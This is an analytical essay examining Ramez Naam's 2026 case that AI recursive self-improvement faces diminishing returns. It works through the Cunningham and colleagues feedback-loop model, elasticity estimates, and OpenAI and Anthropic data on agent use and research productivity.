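# Ramez Naam's argument that AI self-improvement faces diminishing returns

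## What did Ramez Naam argue, and what is he arguing against?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that improvements in AI feed back into the research that produces the next AI. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect this to end in a runaway, in which each model designs a better one in less time than it took to design that model, and machines far surpass human intelligence within a year or even days. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks this is unlikely. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that today's feedback loop is probably too weak for a runaway because improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step. He argues that these diminishing returns would remain even if fully autonomous AIs did all the research and coding.

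### The essays and their author

That essay came out on 19 October 2026. Its companion, Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), came out on 27 September. Both ran on the blog of Noah Smith, an economics writer who had debated the subject with Naam privately and persuaded him to write up his case. Smith calls himself agnostic about the conclusion.

Naam is an unlikely sceptic. He is a computer scientist who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, a clean-technology investor and a science-fiction author, according to the biographical note in his *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He doubts that a singularity will happen, yet the magazine proto.life lists him as chair of energy and environment at Singularity University. Smith, who credits him with foreseeing the solar and battery booms, expressed some surprise at his position. Naam also favours the broad spread of AI capabilities,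 which he calls plural AI, and regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. That preference is easier to hold if no single AI can get far ahead of the rest, but the case for diminishing returns has to be judged on its own evidence.

Naam was already expressing these doubts in early 2014, when he wrote two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) responded with a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. In the updated version of one post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam called a sudden leap to godlike AI "almost certainly wrong" and supported this with a simple calculation, which assumes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only 19%,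 and the gains would keep shrinking, so together they would at most double the first AI's intelligence. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that the calculation assumes fixed resources, when a capable AI might obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. Gwern also argued that small advantages in intelligence can compound into large ones.

Naam also argued that nobody had a commercial reason to build a sentient machine. Investors have since funded work on capability, if not sentience. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and investors organising around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is starting to close. Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it.

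### Good's argument and the step Naam denies

The idea of the runaway goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing, as Salvaggio (2026) recalls in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
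2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Naam denies step 4. He does not need to dispute the others, and his essays allow for AIs that do all the research by themselves. His objection is that Good does not specify how much "better" the next machine would be. A machine may be able to design a better one but gain little by it, or need far more time and computing power to do so.

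The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument most carefully, in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a machine more intelligent than any human can design one more intelligent than itself, that the new machine can do the same, and that if every machine does what it can, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. But the machines in such a sequence could keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent than the first. Chalmers considered the case in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to a total of only about 21%, however many generations follow. If every generation gained the full 10%, fifty generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The outcome depends on whether the gains hold up, and Good offered no reason to think that they would.

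Those who expect returns to hold up can point to AI's recent progress in other fields. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. His main argument, which Smith quotes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), is an analogy with mathematics. Models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, and AI research resembles mathematics in that a machine can check many of the answers and practise thousands of times. He expects better algorithms to arrive radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. AI companies also take the prospect seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

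Patel's analogy gives a reason to believe that AI will become good at research. Naam's question is what happens after that.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims. The paper appeared twelve days before Naam's first essay, whose opening chart cites a model from the same research institute.

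The weakest claim is that AI can do the research. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Such AI would not immediately replace human researchers, since slow adoption or regulation could keep them in their jobs.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter condition, because AI progress would have to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This is hard to detect from outside. Those inputs have been growing fast, so fast progress doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

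An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, is growth without limit in finite time. If AIs needed two years of work to double their own speed, the next doubling would take them one year, the one after that six months, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. As Chalmers concedes, physical limits would stop the process somewhere, though perhaps far beyond human ability.

Growth can also accelerate forever without ending in an explosion. A quantity that grows like e^(t²) keeps speeding up but has a finite value on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, draws attention to this neglected class of growth. Under its condition for explosive growth, the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop must shrink rapidly towards zero, which can't happen if each new model still takes months to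 train.

Naam accepts that AI research could be automated, but current data make him doubt that the resulting acceleration would sustain itself, and so he also doubts that there would be an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after full automation, labs could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that AI would progress much faster than it does today. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the feedback loop outweighed diminishing returns. Nothing in Naam's two essays rules out a large jump in speed that later fades.

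### Terms and measures

Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies count tokens to measure how much work their models do, or at least how much text they produce. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps on its own, for example by writing code, running it, looking at the result and trying again. A swarm is many agents working on one problem at the same time.

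Computing power, or compute, has three uses in AI development. Training compute produces the models that companies release. Experimental compute tests research ideas, often by training trial models that the public never sees. Inference compute runs finished models, including agents that do research. Automated researchers need inference compute to run and experimental compute to test their ideas, so a company could have plenty of one and too little of the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

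The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one of two measures of AI ability that recur in the debate, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, estimates each benchmark's difficulty by comparing models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting.

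The time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, roughly 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by spring 2026. At a 50% success rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours.

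### The findings and the caveats

Naam boils the September essay down to four findings:

- Models find real AI research harder than their benchmark results would imply. At OpenAI they still needed a person's help with research tasks far shorter than the ones that coding tests had led him to think they could manage.
- A huge rise in AI activity yields only a modest rise in useful work. Token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold.
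- Keeping up the pace takes ever more resources, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the present rate of progress.
- The loop does not yet look self-sustaining, and a tentative estimate puts it at five to ten times below the necessary strength.

Only the estimate of the loop's strength bears directly on the conclusion, and it depends on quantities that nobody outside the labs knows well. The other findings explain why a weak loop would be unsurprising. Smith adds an argument from the same essay that Naam's recap leaves out, that AI progress shows no sign yet of speeding up. This part of the case is probably the easiest to challenge, because in November METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for most of it.

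In the October essay, Naam considers the objection that running millions or billions of AI minds in parallel could make up for a weak self-improvement loop. Many people at the time credited a swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Naam answers that extra agents mostly help to solve many problems sooner. They do much less to increase intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems, and those gains often shrink quickly and may level off. He leaves open whether groups of agents could produce the conceptual breakthroughs that a self-sustaining loop might require.

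Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", and he holds that narrow superintelligence already exists. He also writes "I could be wrong" and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He admits he has less experimental data on swarms than he would like, and promises to recalibrate as more comes in. His conclusion describes the self-improvement loop as it stood in autumn 2026 and may not hold later. Cunningham and colleagues also judge the feedback too weak at present to sustain an acceleration, but they find that it appears to be getting stronger.

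## How strong must the feedback loop be to sustain itself?

Judging whether a feedback loop is too weak requires a measure of its strength and a threshold for being strong enough. Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research adds to an economy's stock of ideas. In the AI version, algorithmic efficiency replaces the stock of ideas, and both people and AI add to it.

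Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Matching GPT-2's performance took about 1/700 as much training time in 2026 as in 2019, so efficiency by this measure rose about 700-fold. The question is whether such gains speed up the search for further gains enough to keep progress accelerating.

### Why the threshold is one

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 10% more research yields about 5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 at every scale, a lab needs four times as much research to double its rate of discovery.

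The strength of the feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, then the original gain speeds up discovery by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, and the loop's strength is 0.6. If any link's strength is close to zero, the whole loop's strength is too, even if the other links are strong.

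Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, whether or not AI does any of the research. They help if they give researchers better tools, and they hinder if researchers have already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop and add its strength to the first loop's to get the total elasticity of discovery with respect to algorithmic efficiency. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the strength of the direct loop alone is well below one, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more research.

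The threshold is one because "discovery" in this model means the amount added to efficiency each year, not the percentage. A stock of 10 that gains 1 a year grows by 10%, but once it reaches 100, it must gain 10 a year to keep growing at that rate. Discovery must therefore rise in proportion to the stock to keep the growth rate steady, which means an elasticity of one. Growth slows as algorithms improve if the elasticity is below one, and speeds up without extra staff or chips if it is above one.

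If the total elasticity E stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1), where A is algorithmic efficiency. When E is 0.6, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.4), cutting it to about 40% of its previous value. When E is 1.2, the same gain multiplies it by 10^0.2, an increase of about 58%. The three cases in the table all start at a growth rate that would triple efficiency in a year.

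| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Years taken by the first, second and third tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% of the starting rate | 3.4, 8.6, 21.7 |
| 1.0 | the starting rate | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 158% of the starting rate | 1.7, 1.1, 0.7 |

At 0.6, progress never stops, but the third tenfold gain takes more than two decades. At 1.2, the intervals between tenfold gains shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about four and a half years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

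That last result depends on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold. One is that feedback is instant. In reality each trip around the loop takes time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest.

The other assumption is that the elasticity stays at 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change, and they give two reasons why an acceleration might be only a spurt. First, some algorithms have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's potential, nobody can improve it more than twofold. Second, AI may help with only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, even cutting that one's cost to nothing would only double overall efficiency. In *RSI Simulator*,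 a web game and model explorer built on the paper, Robinson (2026) thinks such a spurt is likely if computing power remains a bottleneck.

### The three links

The link from AI capability to discovery is the hardest to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues split it into two links, from AI capability to research effort and from research effort to discovery. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute, and they assume it contributes to discovery in the same way whatever its source. This lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve, but their predictions would be wrong if AI ran out of useful discoveries sooner than people do.

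Four elasticities then matter:

- *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery.
- *b* is the response of discovery to research effort.
- *r* is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- *c* is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The direct loop has strength *a* and the loop through AI has strength *b × r × c*, so acceleration sustains itself when

a + (b × r × c) > 1.

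Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

[b / (1 − a)] × r × c > 1.

The division is valid as long as *a* is below one, meaning the direct loop could not sustain an acceleration without AI. The fraction in brackets is the return to research, or the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each percent of growth in research effort supports over the long run. Economists can estimate it from two historical growth rates without knowing *a* or *b*.

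Tracing a small improvement through the loop explains the condition. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, models become *c* percent more capable, which adds *r × c* percent to research effort. That extra effort raises efficiency again, by an amount that depends on the return to research. If this second rise exceeds 1%, the loop has produced a larger improvement than the one that started it.

This product of three links reaches one exactly when the total elasticity does, so either number can be used to tell whether the loop sustains itself. Below one, the two can differ, and the total elasticity determines how quickly the loop fades. Suppose the product is 0.6 and the return to research is 1. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the total elasticity is also 0.6, and a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to 40% of its earlier value. If *a* is −1 and *b* is 2, the return to research is still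 1, but the total elasticity is only 0.2, and the same gain cuts the growth rate to 16%.

### How the authors get 15%

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and the staff and chips that labs devote to research have grown at about the same rate, by available estimates.

They use 6.5 for *c*, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Elasticities need percentages, but the ECI measures capability in points, so they define capability as e^ECI. Each extra point then multiplies capability by e, or about 2.7. Across the models that Epoch AI has scored, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with about 6.5 more ECI points, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does. Using a base other than e would not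 affect the result, because *r* and *c* would change in opposite directions and their product would stay the same.

The assumption that algorithms and compute are interchangeable could make the loop look stronger than it is. The paper cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues showing that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only while compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability once there is too little compute to exploit them. They add that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because compute was growing. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for other kinds.

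With these values, the condition becomes 1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so *r* must exceed about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort or productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

### How they get 9%

No study has measured *r* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer it from what engineers say about AI. They start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers then varied and were not conclusively above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the company's engineers reported that using Claude made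 them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09.

So the loop had 9/15 of the strength it needed to sustain itself. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope result. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

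The 9% figure seems too high. The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4% per point. Research productivity also rises less than researchers' productivity, because much research spending goes on computing power. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

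However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the loop's future depends on the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues believe that gain is rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The survey does not show when the gain came, so it can't establish whether the loop was still below the threshold by the summer of 2026.

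The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. One estimate in the paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. But effort may well have grown faster than that, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

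### Where "five to ten times" may come from

The shortfall that Naam reports, of five to ten times, is three to six times the one in the paper whose model he credits.

The most likely explanation is that he estimated *r* in another way. Cunningham and colleagues offer a second method, which uses spending instead of a survey. They treat the AI workforce as inference compute multiplied by a quality factor, which is capability raised to the power gamma (γ). Gamma measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Existing estimates range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers.

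What remains is to find out how much difference a larger AI workforce makes to research as a whole. Here the authors use a standard result from economics. A lab that spends its money well will shift it between people, experiments and inference until the last dollar does equal good in each. When that is so, the share of the budget that goes on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. This gives

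r = γ × (inference's share of research spending).

If a lab spends 10% of its research budget on inference, *r* is between 0.015 and 0.03. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, which is five to ten times too weak. This is close enough to Naam's range to suggest that he used this method with a share of about 10%, although that is an inference from the numbers. Other corrections give similar results. For example, a fourfold gain for people who make up a third of research effort leaves the loop about five times too weak, and a twofold gain leaves it about eleven times too weak.

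| Basis for the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, applied to all research | 9% | 1.7 |
| Twofold gain, applied to all research | 4% | 3.5 |
| 1.4-fold gain, applied to all research | 2% | 7 |
| Fourfold gain, applied to people only (a third of effort) | 3% | 5 |
| γ formula, 20% of spending on inference | 3–6% | 2.5–5 |
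| γ formula, 10% of spending on inference | 1.5–3% | 5–10 |
| γ formula, 5% of spending on inference | 0.75–1.5% | 10–20 |

Every row uses a return to research of 1 and *c* = 6.5. The first row is the authors' own calibration, and the others are calculated from figures they report.

The spending route doesn't depend on engineers' impressions of their own productivity, but its inputs are poor. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend on inference for research. The estimates of gamma draw on work from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. The rule that spending shares equal elasticities also assumes that labs have chosen the right mix of spending. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it hadn't. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding inference must have taken up no more than 1% of OpenAI's research compute at the start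 of those six months. A formula based on that share would have made AI look nearly worthless to research just before the company decided to use far more of it.

The estimate of the loop's strength based on spending also goes out of date quickly, because it doubles if the share of spending on inference doubles. At the upper value of gamma, the loop would reach the threshold once inference took about half of research spending, but at the lower value it would fall slightly short even if inference took the whole budget.

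Naam therefore agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was too weak to sustain itself in 2026, and most of the plausible inputs support them. What to expect next depends on how far it fell short. A loop that is 1.7 times too weak could cross the threshold after a moderate rise in what each new model adds to research, the kind of rise that Cunningham and colleagues think is already under way. One that is ten times too weak would need a change in how labs do research. The estimate of the shortfall depends heavily on a spending share that labs have not published. Naam's "five to ten times" is reasonable given the thin evidence, and he is right to call it tentative.

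### Loops through inference and money

All these estimates are for the feedback loop that runs through better training algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe two other loops that their calibration leaves out, and each could only add to the total.

One of these loops works by lowering the cost of inference. If AI finds cheaper ways to run models, the same chips can support more automated researchers, who can then look for further savings and better training methods. According to the paper, this loop is currently weak. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements early on, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

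The economic loop is potentially much larger. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same process across a whole economy, where AI workers raise output and some of the extra output goes into computing power to train and run more AI. Within a single company, Cunningham and colleagues regard the effect as "self-evidently already occurring".

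Money strengthens the feedback in two ways. It buys experimental and inference compute, which speed up the search for better algorithms. It also buys training compute and data, which raise capability even if nobody finds a better algorithm. In principle, this second path could sustain an acceleration alone. With the economic loop included, the strengths of all these paths must add up to more than one for the acceleration to sustain itself, so the loop through algorithms no longer has to exceed one by itself.

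The paper doesn't estimate how much this adds, but its other values allow a rough illustration, which ignores data and assumes that experimental and inference compute make up two thirds of research spending. If each extra ECI point raised a lab's budget by 4%, the extra training compute would add about 0.26 to the total and the extra research compute about 0.17. The algorithmic loop, at 9% per point, adds about 0.59, which brings the total to just over one. If that loop is as weak as Naam thinks, the budget would have to grow by 7 or 8% per point for the total to reach one.

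Such figures are not absurd. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. Over the same period, Claude's ECI score rose by at least ten points a year. If rising capability were the only cause of rising revenue, each point would have raised revenue by roughly 10%. That surely overstates the effect, because revenue also grows when more customers discover what existing models can do. Labs also fund most of their spending with investors' money, and investors respond to expectations that may change suddenly.

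The feedback loop also faces physical and economic limits. One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't. AI has also had little effect on the wider economy so far. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If productivity does not pick up, AI companies may eventually run short of money to invest.

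Leaving out the economic loop therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration look less likely than it is, though nobody has measured by how much. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calibration partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic loops are slower. An acceleration that had to wait for new data centres and chip factories would take years, so including the loop would do little to weaken Naam's case against a takeoff within days or months.

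## Does more AI activity produce more research?

Much of Naam's evidence on how much AI adds to research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It came out on 6 September, three weeks before Naam's first essay.

### What OpenAI counted

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people have worked out how to run many agents at once, while most still use them hesitantly. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each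 day of human work.

Naam compares a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher with a 1.6-fold rise in experiments. Neither figure appears in the text of OpenAI's report, so he presumably worked them out from its charts. The two figures may also cover different people, because OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but counts experiments per "active experimenter". If agents enabled more people to run experiments, the total number of experiments grew by more than the number per experimenter. In August the number per experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had also grown significantly.

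Taken at face value, the two numbers give an elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens of

ln 1.6 / ln 124 = 0.47 / 4.82 ≈ 0.1.

At that elasticity, doubling token use yields about 7% more experiments, so doubling the number of experiments takes about a thousand times as many tokens. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agents' work at customer prices and finds that this value doubles about monthly. A year of such growth would slightly more than double the number of experiments and raise the median researcher's spending to about $2.5 million a day.

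Naam's "five to ten times" may come from this elasticity rather than from a spending share. One part of the September essay has the heading "OpenAI's Data Shows How Weak the Loop Is", and the spending formula of Cunningham and colleagues gives the same range when 0.1 replaces inference's share. Naam's figure would then depend heavily on whether 0.1 is a fair estimate.

### How far to trust the estimate

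OpenAI's other inputs were also changing. If extra chips account for some of the extra experiments, the effect of tokens was even smaller than 0.1.

The low starting point creates the opposite problem, because an elasticity averaged over a rise from almost nothing is a poor guide to what the next doubling will do. Suppose that returns don't diminish at all, so every token is as useful as the last, and that agents begin by adding one experiment for every 200 that people run unaided. A 124-fold increase in tokens then raises the agents' contribution from one experiment to 124, and the total from 201 to 324, a 1.6-fold rise. That matches Naam's figures, but the next doubling of tokens would add 38% more experiments instead of 7%. With 0.38 in the formula, the loop is only 1.3 to 2.7 times too weak.

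Much of the rise also came very late, but this has little effect on the average elasticity. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, OpenAI's chart shows that the median researcher's spending stayed at around $150 to $165 a day into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Experiments take time to set up and run, so many of the later tokens may not have had time to produce results. If token use followed the same path as spending, it was about a quarter as high in July as in late August, and using July's level only raises the average elasticity from 0.10 to 0.14.

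Later data favour Naam. On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from its charts that token use had risen about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If every token had stayed equally useful, this tenfold rise would have more than doubled the number of experiments. Returns measured in experiments therefore do diminish, and the evidence for this is better now than when Naam wrote.

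The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, though, and a shortage of chips may have limited it. Every experiment needs computing power, however quickly an agent writes the code for it. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Since researchers found a use for most of the spare chips within a week, they were probably short of chips rather than experiments to run.

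This doesn't restore the case for a self-improvement loop, because an agent that can't get chips adds little to research however capable it is, and the same shortage could hold back fully automated researchers. But it does mean that the low elasticity isn't evidence that the agents work badly, and that buying more chips would raise the return on tokens.

The experiments may also have become more informative, which a count of experiments doesn't measure. Agents may catch bugs before a run begins, or free researchers to think harder about what to test. If each experiment had become twice as informative, research would have grown 3.2-fold, the elasticity would be 0.24, and the loop would be two to four times too weak. The average experiment could also have become less informative, since people who can launch experiments easily will launch some that they would once have thought not worth the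 trouble. OpenAI has published no measure of the value of its experiments. It did sort agents' tokens by type of work, and only a minimal fraction went to high-level planning, so the agents probably didn't choose many of the experiments themselves.

Finally, many of the tokens may have gone to jobs that had little value or that would not show up in a count of experiments. OpenAI's researchers increasingly used agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents saved time in these cases, but it can also be worth leaving an agent to watch a run overnight even if it rarely finds anything, as long as it costs little. People tend to use a cheap input until the last unit does them hardly any good, even when the first units were very valuable. This objection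 does little to weaken Naam's argument, because his argument is about what further tokens will add.

### Real research tasks and coding benchmarks

OpenAI also examined whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged the result. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" that can do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, because the definition allows for human direction.

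*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their unaided time horizon on OpenAI's own research, meaning the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably two or three hours. On METR's tasks, the best models had already reached about 12 hours by spring. The gap is at least fourfold, and wider if newer models have since extended the horizon on METR's tasks.

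Part of the gap comes from differences in the tasks. A benchmark task comes with full instructions, a working environment and a way to score the answer, while a researcher's request may depend on things that colleagues know but nobody has written down. Another part comes from how human times are measured. The people who set METR's human times are usually new to a task, and a researcher who works in the same code every day would finish sooner, so the same work can count as a long task on the benchmark but a short one inside the company.

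The two sources also define success differently. A researcher may step in because the plan has changed or to save time, even when the agent would have succeeded alone, which makes agents look less capable than they are. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, which probably makes agents look more capable, since they probably do worst on work that is hard to check.

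A single horizon also doesn't show how much agents' performance varies between tasks. Udinmwen gives a 79% success rate for checking training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. A research project needs all of its parts to work, so the tasks agents do badly can delay the whole project.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in a real lab, but it is less clear how much this matters in the long run. The benchmark horizon grew about ninefold between 2024 and 2025, so at that pace a four- or fivefold gap would delay agents by less than a year. The gap would be a lasting obstacle only if it widened as tasks got longer.

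### Code and productivity

Measured gains are far larger for code than for experiments. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, and according to Salvaggio, the company claimed in May that Claude had written 80% of its merged code. Grendel1209 sees a similar eightfold rise in OpenAI's lines of code per contributor but doubts that it translates neatly into productivity. That doubt is probably justified, because an agent can write long code as easily as short code. OpenAI itself describes code volume as easy to gather and hard to interpret.

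The gains are smaller when people estimate their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold increase, while respondents to METR's survey estimated a 1.4-fold to twofold increase. Anthropic's staff may report larger gains because they have better models and more practice, but the question is also ambiguous. Someone who uses an agent to build a tool that wasn't worth building by hand has produced more, though the extra output may be worth less than their previous work.

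An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

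That gain comes on top of whatever the older model already provided. Research as a whole would speed up less than this task did, because the task had a single number to improve, which is the kind of work that suits AI best, and because people's time is only one input to research. If all research did speed up as much, the loop would meet the 15% threshold as long as the two models were within about four ECI points of each other.

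Academic publishing offers a comparison from outside the labs. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Output per author had risen since late 2022, mostly because teams of co-authors had grown. Papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems, and errors in theorems had not become rarer. The analysis dates from June, before OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, but such a result would barely change these averages anyway. The averages do suggest that people can produce many more papers with AI without putting more into each one.

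### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers a general explanation for why so much activity yields so little: he thinks losses and repetition increase as labs add compute and agents. He accepts that models have become central to building their successors, and he expects at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that runaway improvement would require each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, with no loss of efficiency, so he expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential.

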